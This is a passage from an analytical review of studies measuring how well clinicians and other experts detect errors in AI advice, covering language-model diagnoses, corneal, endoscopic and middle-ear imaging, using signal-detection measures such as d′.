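Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. As noted earlier, radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. The researchers' figures for how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis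 make it possible to check whether they also got better at spotting its errors:

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Accepted correct diagnosis | Accepted incorrect diagnosis | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8–2.1 |
| Five possible diagnoses (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | −0.2–0.8 |

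The researchers reported acceptance separately for correct and incorrect explanations, which is why the figures are ranges. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning accepted incorrect diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better because they accepted more correct diagnoses and because GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when asked to reason in steps. The quality of the reasoning did not seem to affect their decisions. They accepted correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was sound and 94% when it contained errors.

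The list of five was much more harmful when its first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of anything else. However, GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format, so the list may have been wrong on cases where radiologists were easier to mislead. Among the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

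A study in *Radiology* (August 2026) measured how persuasive the reasons were. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with advice from one of two models. GPT-5 was right on 76% of cases, working from radiologists' written descriptions, and GPT-4o was right on 27%, working from the images. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first assessed the cases without help and chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

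Better-written reasons made readers accept more correct and incorrect suggestions, with a larger effect on incorrect ones. They multiplied the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion by 1.71. They multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct one by 0.79, so the odds of accepting it rose by a factor of about 1.27. A reader who would otherwise have accepted half of each would then accept 63% of incorrect suggestions and 56% of correct ones. In one case, a model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour, which grows from the lining of the lung, as a synovial sarcoma. Its argument was persuasive, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

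Expertise had the opposite effect on wrong advice, multiplying the odds of accepting it by 0.54. With expertise, the same reader would accept about 35% of incorrect suggestions. Specialists who distrusted all advice would also accept fewer incorrect suggestions, but expertise also doubled the odds of what the researchers considered adequate interaction with the model. One model was usually right and the other usually wrong, so distrusting both would have helped little overall. The specialists were therefore probably better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, perhaps because they already knew more of the diagnoses.

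*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, and correct explanations did not improve it compared with no explanation.

Even people who know a subject well can look for the wrong signs of quality. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players agreed on an answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates, and then made a final choice. Correct AI answers tended to come with coherent reasoning that showed an understanding of the question, but players put more trust in surface similarity and quotations. In disagreements, picking the side favoured by the models' stated confidence did little better than chance.

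Mistakes were also harder to correct when one AI agreed with the players. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the right one, the players failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. They may have treated the agreement as independent confirmation, as the people judging used cars did.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

People can doubt advice without changing their decisions. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured doubt and decisions separately in a study of *EduPanel*, a tool that uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons for each score. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten such qualities, first alone and then with EduPanel's scores and reasons visible. They also rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had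 told them that EduPanel could be wrong, but not that some scores contained planted errors.

The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the sound scores. In terms of acceptance, they let through 90% of correct advice and 56% of incorrect advice, for a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.7. They caught larger errors more often:

| Distance of the planted score from EduPanel's own | Caught | d′ |
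|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

These rates probably overstate the raters' ability to catch errors. The researchers had discarded eight planted errors because expert opinion was unclear or spotting them required knowledge from outside the video. A rater who had already given a video a 2 would also naturally disagree with a planted 5, so the d′ again includes judgments raters made before they saw the advice.

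The same skill would be of limited use on text with few errors. At the hallucination rate Asgari and colleagues found, about 15 of every 1,000 sentences would be false. A reader who caught 44% of them and wrongly doubted 10% of the rest would flag 6 or 7 false sentences and 99 accurate ones.

Raters seldom changed their own scores, whatever they thought of EduPanel's. They revised 21% of their ratings when EduPanel's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Only 17% of the revisions made alongside planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. This was about 11 of the 312 ratings made alongside planted errors, even though the raters had failed to object to more than half of those errors.

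This reluctance was fairly harmless because a rater's first answer stood unless they changed it. In the discharge-summary trial, the model's draft stood unless the clinician changed it, so an error that a clinician noticed but didn't correct would have gone into the record. The harm from inaction therefore depends on whose version is the default. Having professionals answer first protects them from bad advice but also leads them to make less use of good advice. In the video study, the average error on unaltered items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after raters saw EduPanel's scores, and some of the improvement may have come from rating the same videos a second time.

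The raters also missed errors that EduPanel found. One biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but EduPanel flagged the error. If EduPanel had missed it too, none of the raters could have corrected it.

### Whether the models were better than their reviewers

Only some of these experiments tested people against a model that was more accurate than they were:

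| Task | Model | Model compared with unaided participants |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology cases with explanations | GPT-4 | More accurate |
| Simulated consultations | GPT-4o and a smaller version | No significant difference |
| Written cases with planted errors | GPT-4o | No unaided group, and researchers set the error rate |
| Teaching videos | Gemini 3 Flash | About level with the median rater |
| Quiz questions | 16 systems, including some based on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Varied, with systems right on 30% to 80% |

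In the first of these, GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases, outperforming even the radiologists who saw its advice. Radiologists shown its step-by-step reasoning scored 12 points higher than the unaided group, so the unaided group must have been right on fewer than 68% of cases. Those shown the reasoning still rejected about 70% of the incorrect diagnoses. These specialists therefore recognised many of the model's errors despite being less accurate than it was, although they would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

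In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, also found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. These results show that doctors leave good advice unused, but not whether they reject bad advice more often than good.

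By late 2026, newer generations had replaced all the models in the table, including GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), as well as GPT-5, which was used in the chest-imaging study. With newer models, d′ could be higher or lower. If their remaining errors are smaller and their reasons better written, the video and chest-imaging results suggest that reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors. But newer models could also make checking easier by quoting the passages that support each claim, although a physician would still have to judge whether the conclusion follows from them.

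## Endoscopy, cornea and middle ear: specialists compared with weaker and stronger AI

Studies of the cornea, colon, gullet and middle ear include AIs that were worse than the specialists, about as good, and much better. Most of these studies also record what specialists did when the AI contradicted them, so we can calculate d′ over disagreements.

### Corneal specialists and a weaker AI

Keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, can come from an infection or from the patient's own immune system, and the cause affects whether a doctor should prescribe steroid drops. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025) asked 23 ophthalmologists to tell the two types apart in 60 photographs, first alone and then with an AI system called CorneAI. The system had classified all 60 correctly, but the researchers changed its answer on 18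 where the distinction was difficult, which cut its accuracy to 70%.

| Readers | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy when advice was correct, before and after | Accuracy when advice was incorrect, before and after | d′ over disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 corneal specialists | 82% | 91% → 96% | 60% → 53% | 1.3 |
| 7 other qualified ophthalmologists | 74% | 80% → 92% | 59% → 30% | 0.3 |
| 9 residents | 71% | 79% → 89% | 53% → 33% | 0.3 |

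Incorrect advice significantly lowered the accuracy of the residents and of the ophthalmologists who did not specialise in the cornea. The cornea specialists' accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the incorrect advice did not mislead the specialists. But with only 126 readings, a real fall of that size is quite possible.

The last column is calculated from the net changes, assuming nobody moved away from the AI's advice. The specialists were initially wrong in about 27 readings where the AI was right, and corrected about 15 of them. They were initially right in 76 readings where the AI was wrong, and gave up 9 of those answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they therefore accepted 55% of its correct advice and 12% of its incorrect advice. The other ophthalmologists accepted 61% and 49%, so they changed their minds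 almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

The specialists did this on hard images. Working alone, they were right on 60% of the images with false answers, compared with 91% of the rest, and on the three such images of bacterial keratitis they were right 29% of the time. In this respect the planted errors resemble those of a real AI, which tend to fall on cases that people find difficult. But a real system with 70% accuracy would probably make some obvious mistakes too.

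After seeing the advice, the specialists went against it in 79 readings and were right in 67 (85%). They were more accurate than the altered AI, so even an expert who ignored its advice would usually have been right when the two disagreed. A harder test would use an AI that is usually right when it and the specialists disagree, and check whether they can still identify its errors.

### Colonoscopy with an AI of similar accuracy

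The colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Ten expert endoscopists and 11 less experienced ones judged whether the lesions in 504 videos were adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, first without an AI's diagnosis and later with it on the screen. The AI was 79% accurate, close to the experts' unaided accuracy.

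Reverberi and colleagues report how much the odds of a correct diagnosis changed once the endoscopists could see the AI's opinion:

| Endoscopists | Odds multiplied by, when the AI was correct | Odds multiplied by, when the AI was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.22 | 0.45 |
| Less experienced | 3.65 | 0.63 |

Both groups followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but the experts gained less from the AI when it was right and lost more when it was wrong. Without each group's acceptance rates, these ratios give only a rough estimate of d′. Dividing their logarithms by 1.7, a common approximation, suggests that seeing the advice raised d′ over all cases by about 0.2 for experts and 0.5 for the others. This conversion counts every wrong diagnosis as agreement with a wrong AI, although endoscopists could also answer "uncertain".

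Reverberi and colleagues suggest that caution led the experts to accept the AI's false reports of adenomas more often than the less experienced endoscopists did. A missed adenoma is usually worse than the needless removal of a harmless growth. With AI, the experts found more adenomas but did not get better at recognising harmless lesions, whereas the less experienced group improved at both. Experts are unlikely to be worse judges of advice than beginners. As in the earlier biopsy example, a specialist who weighs the two errors differently can accept more wrong advice without being less able to recognise it.

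The endoscopists also had a clue that the corneal specialists may have lacked. The AI's diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, and sometimes it gave none. The endoscopists treated this as hesitation. They rated how confident the AI seemed about each lesion, and their ratings tracked both its accuracy and their own willingness to follow it:

| How confident the AI seemed | AI accuracy | Initial disagreements in which the endoscopist adopted the AI's diagnosis |
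|---|---|---|
| Very low | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 72% | 44% |
| High | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 91% | 89% |

In the 2024 melanoma experiment, by contrast, clinicians' trust hardly varied with the AI's stated certainty. Clinicians may find a verdict that visibly wavers easier to use than a number for the AI's certainty. However, the endoscopists rated the AI's confidence in the same session as they made their own diagnosis, so some may have called it unsure because they already thought it was wrong.

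When the AI gave a definite verdict, it was right 84.5% of the time. The 79% accuracy figure counts undecided outputs as errors, and they make up about 30% of the errors. Berger and colleagues scored the data this way, so their estimates for colonoscopy partly reflect errors that take no skill to notice, because the AI gave no answer.

Experts and the AI also tended to fail on the same lesions. If experts were as accurate as the AI and their errors were independent of its errors, the two would disagree on about a third of the lesions. In Berger and colleagues' analysis, they disagreed on only 20%. Part of the difference arises because the analysis counted cases where the AI was undecided and the expert was undecided or wrong as agreement.

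### Barrett's esophagus

In Barrett's esophagus, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the gullet, and the changed tissue can become cancerous. Early cancers there are hard to see. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists looked for these early cancers in 96 videos. Each endoscopist watched half of the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the opposite order. The AI laid a coloured heat map over tissue it classified as suspicious. Pathologists had examined tissue from every case.

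The researchers published counts for 1,034 decisions, sorted by whether the AI was right and whether the endoscopist was right before and after seeing its output. On these counts, the AI was right 85% of the time and the experts 71% of the time without it. Treating the task as a yes/no question gives the following results for initial disagreements:

| Endoscopists | Accepted correct advice | Accepted incorrect advice | d′ | c |
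|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

This is the clearest case in the medical studies of specialists who could not tell when a better AI was right. They changed their minds equally often whether the AI was correcting or misleading them. Roser and colleagues attribute the rejection of correct advice to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust machines that they think is especially strong in experienced examiners. But the experts rejected incorrect advice just as often, so general reluctance is only part of the problem. Trusting the AI more would have made them more accurate, but no better at spotting its errors.

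The experts' own knowledge was also of limited help on the cases the AI got wrong. Without AI, they were right on 18 of 42 such decisions (43%), compared with 76% of the decisions that the AI got right. The experts and the AI therefore tended to err on the same cases, which, as predicted in an earlier section, weakens experts as checkers. As a result, their d′ for telling correct advice from incorrect advice was about 0.4 over all cases, slightly lower than the 0.5 they would have had by ignoring the advice.

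The experts' d′ of zero is a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about ±0.7, because it rests on 18 disagreements with incorrect advice. Some examiners also recognised that disease was present but marked the wrong place, which does not fit the yes/no assumption. The number of experts is unclear too. Roser and colleagues report four, but their counts include 282 expert decisions, more than four people could have made on 48 videos each. Six experts would fit that total.

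As in the colonoscopy study, the AI's display gave some indication of its reliability. When endoscopists changed a wrong decision to a right one, the heat map stayed on the screen continuously for more than three seconds in 82% of cases, compared with only 38% when they changed a right decision to a wrong one. Endoscopists who had learned to distrust a flickering heat map might have avoided some errors. In interviews, the endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, beyond a feeling that something was not right.

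Roser and colleagues estimate that blind trust in the AI would have made about 16% more decisions correct. That figure counts the correct advice that endoscopists disregarded but omits the 5% of decisions in which they were right and the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by 11 points, from about 74% to 85%.

### The middle ear: good discrimination and mostly wrong overrides

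The most accurate AI in this group diagnosed middle ear disease. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 images of eardrums to three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents. The main task was to decide whether each image showed a lasting hole in the eardrum, fluid behind it, or neither. Three months later, the same doctors saw the images again in a new order, this time with the AI's answers, which were right for 95 of the images.

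Yi and colleagues report how often each group accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their first one, and how often the final answer was then correct. An accepted answer that turned out to be correct must have been correct advice. A rejected answer must have been incorrect advice if the doctor's final answer was right. The remaining cases are less certain, because with three options the doctor and the AI can give different wrong answers. Assuming that this never happened, the counts are as follows:

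| Readers | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Accepted correct advice | Accepted incorrect advice | d′ | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 48 of 63 (76%) | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1.7 | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 152 of 168 (90%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 1.9 | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 179 of 219 (82%) | 9 of 17 (53%) | 0.8 | 8 of 48 (17%) |

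The professors rejected 85% of this AI's incorrect advice and only 24% of its correct advice, but most of their overrides were still wrong. Their d′ of 1.7 is four times the value for the pooled data in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, even though this AI was 16 percentage points more accurate than they were.

Both results hold because correct advice was far more common than incorrect advice. When the professors and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 63 times and wrong 13 times. The professors rejected 24% of the correct advice, which led to 15 wrong overrides, and 85% of the incorrect advice, which led to 11 right ones. If the AI had been right in half of the disagreements, 78% of the overrides would have been right at the same rejection rates.

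The professors still improved their record considerably by choosing which advice to reject. If they had kept their first answer every time, only 13 of 76 overrides (17%) would have been right, close to the 16% that the formula for independent errors predicts. With their choices, 42% of overrides were right. For more than half to be right, they would have had to reject incorrect advice at least 4.8 times as often as correct advice, and their actual ratio was 3.6.

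The professors' cut-off was therefore a bigger problem than their discrimination. Their c was about 0.15, meaning they were slightly reluctant to accept advice. With the same d′, the best c would have been about −0.9. They would then have rejected roughly 6 of the 13 incorrect answers and 2 of the 63 correct ones, and done better than by accepting everything. In the Barrett's study, no cut-off could have achieved this, because the experts' d′ was zero.

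With AI advice, the senior residents were more accurate than the professors, mainly because they accepted more of the correct advice. Their d′ was at least as high as the professors', although they had been right on only 65% of images without AI. When incorrect advice contradicted the junior residents' own answers, they accepted it about half the time. Some training seems to matter, but the professors' extra experience gave them no visible advantage in judging the AI's answers.

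### How firm the professors' result is

The AI made only five errors, so the three professors received incorrect advice 15 times. If they had accepted two more of the 13 incorrect answers that contradicted them, their d′ would have been 1.2. The 13 cases are also not independent, because they involve the same few images and people. If the AI's error on one of those images was obvious, it would have raised all three professors' scores.

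The three-answer assumption matters less. At most two of the professors' 15 wrong overrides could have been cases where the AI was also wrong, because there were only 15 pieces of incorrect advice, so their d′ must be between 1.7 and 1.9. The same reasoning gives 1.9 to 2.4 for the senior residents and 0.8 to 1.4 for the junior residents.

Doctors also change their minds without any advice, which is a harder problem. In at least 13 readings, a professor first gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later with the AI's answer in view. These reversals make up about 6% of the cases in which the professors had agreed with the AI, and Yi and colleagues think they reflect ordinary variation between readings.

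This variation can look like good judgement. Suppose a professor ignored the AI in the second session but, by chance, corrected 30% of their earlier mistakes and changed 6% of their earlier right answers to wrong ones. This method would count the corrections as accepted correct advice and could count the new mistakes as accepted incorrect advice, giving a d′ of about 1. When the professors were first wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 76% of the time, which is too often to be variation alone, so the AI clearly influenced them. But some of their d′ of 1.7 probably comes from reading the images a second time.

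Counting those reversals also lowers the share of the professors' overrides that were right. The figure of 11 in 26 covers only images on which they had first disagreed with the AI. Across all images, about 40 of their final answers differed from the AI's, and 11 of those (28%) were right.

The choice of images probably made errors easier to spot. Two otologists independently labelled every image, and the researchers discarded those they disagreed on, without recording how many. A reference standard based on specialists' agreement makes specialists look better at catching AI errors, as the earlier comparison with biopsy results showed. The test set also left out ears with no abnormal findings.

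The doctors had up to a minute for each reading, but the median reading took three seconds, with or without AI. They saw only the AI's answer, with no probability, heat map or explanation, so the professors must have relied on the image and their own knowledge to decide which advice to reject.

### Why the studies do not form a trend

The three studies that allow the calculation can be set side by side, in order of how far the AI's accuracy exceeded that of the specialists. The last two columns show the share of overrides that would have been right if the specialists had never changed their first answer, and the share that were right after they had seen the advice:

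| Task | Specialists without AI | AI | d′ over disagreements | Overrides right, keeping first answers | Overrides right, after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornea | 82% | 70% | 1.3 | 74% | 85% |
| Barrett's esophagus | 71% | 85% | 0.0 | 24% | 24% |
| Middle ear | 79% | 95% | 1.7 | 17% | 42% |

The specialists' d′ is lowest in the middle row and highest in the last, so these studies don't show discrimination fading as the AI pulls ahead. The AI led the specialists by similar margins in the Barrett's and middle-ear studies, 14 and 16 points, but their d′ was about zero in one and 1.7 in the other. The share of overrides that would have been right if the specialists had used their first answers does fall steadily from the top row to the bottom, as the arithmetic requires.

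The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the results to the accuracy gap. The Barrett's study used tissue samples to establish the correct answers, while the ear study used agreement between two specialists. In the cornea study, the researchers made up the errors. The Barrett's experts watched video and revised their answers soon afterwards, while the professors saw still images three months apart. The definition of "expert" also differed between the studies.

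Comparing groups within a study removes some of these differences, because everyone sees the same images and AI advice. Among the ophthalmologists, the most accurate group had by far the highest d′. In the Barrett's study the experts did no better than the others, and in colonoscopy they seem to have done slightly worse. But these comparisons vary only the people. A junior resident advised by an AI that is 41 points more accurate is a poor stand-in for a professor advised by a future AI with an equally large lead, because the resident also knows less about ear disease.

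### Experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

The direct test is to give comparable specialists the same task with a weaker or a stronger AI. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, with 20 chest radiologists and 10 radiology residents. The readers first looked for lung cancer in 120 chest X-rays without AI. The researchers then split the readers into two groups of equal ability, and each group read the X-rays again with a different AI system. One system was trained on a full set of images and the other on a tenth of it. The readers did not know that there were two systems.

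The stronger AI raised the readers' AUC, a measure of accuracy, from 0.77 to 0.82. With the weaker AI, it stayed at 0.75. Readers changed their reading to match the AI's suggestion in 67% of cases (224 of 334) with the stronger AI and 59% (229 of 386) with the weaker one. In RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), Chang Min Park, who led the study, suggests that people are more easily swayed by an AI that performs well.

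Those percentages combine correct and incorrect suggestions, so they cannot show whether readers told the two apart better with one AI than with the other. Readers could have treated both systems identically and still accepted a larger share of suggestions from the more accurate one. For example, if they accepted 75% of correct suggestions and 45% of incorrect ones from either system, they would accept 67% of all suggestions from an AI that was right in 73% of disagreements, and 59% from one that was right in 47% of them.

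The study does show how an AI's errors change as it improves. RSNA gives each system's accuracy on X-rays of low, intermediate and high difficulty. The margins of error indicate how many images were in each category, which makes it possible to estimate the number of errors:

| Difficulty of the X-ray | Images | Errors by the weaker AI | Errors by the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 4 | 0 |
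| Intermediate | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| High | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| All | 120 | 28 | 14 |

The stronger AI made half as many errors as the weaker one, but nearly all of the improvement was on easy and intermediate images. Hard images accounted for 46% of the weaker AI's errors and 79% of the stronger one's. A radiologist who could reliably correct mistakes on easy images would have had four to correct with the weaker AI and none with the stronger one.

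The 2026 chest-imaging study described in the section on language models comes closer to a full test. RT Medical reports that the researchers randomly assigned readers to the stronger or the weaker of two models and analysed correct and incorrect suggestions separately. But the published odds ratios measure the effects of expertise and of well-written reasons. They don't measure whether readers were better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones with one model than with the other. Each model also generated its own reasons, so the groups differed in more than the accuracy of the suggestions.

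In one case from that study, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and gave reasons that earned the top score for quality. Three of the five readers had first chosen another diagnosis, but all five gave the right one after seeing its advice, according to AuntMinnie. Readers had responded similarly to the persuasive but wrong diagnosis of a sarcoma, so a good argument seems to have swayed them whether or not its conclusion was true.

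Outside medicine, the experiments by Dell'Acqua and by Bailey and Scerbo also varied how good the system was. Their findings of less effort and fewer detected failures with better systems suggest that discrimination could decline, but they could also reflect a greater willingness to accept advice. The figures from these experiments don't give d′ for comparable medical specialists at two levels of AI accuracy.

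An experiment on this question would have to separate two possible effects of a better AI. To test whether rare errors make specialists less careful, researchers could show everyone the same incorrect outputs and vary only the number of correct ones around them. To test whether the remaining errors are harder to recognise, they could keep the error rate fixed and draw the errors from successively better systems. Lee and colleagues changed the error rate and the errors themselves at the same time, as happens when AI improves in practice.

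Good evidence may be scarce because a study would need so many readings. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 1.0 to 0.5, researchers would need about 100 disagreements with incorrect advice at each level of accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time and specialists working alone are right on half of its errors, only one reading in 40 produces such a disagreement. Researchers would therefore need about 4,000 readings with the stronger AI, for example from 20 specialists reading 200 images each. Those 200 images would contain only ten different AI errors, so a convincing result would need more images. By comparison, the three professors in the middle-ear study made 300 readings with AI.
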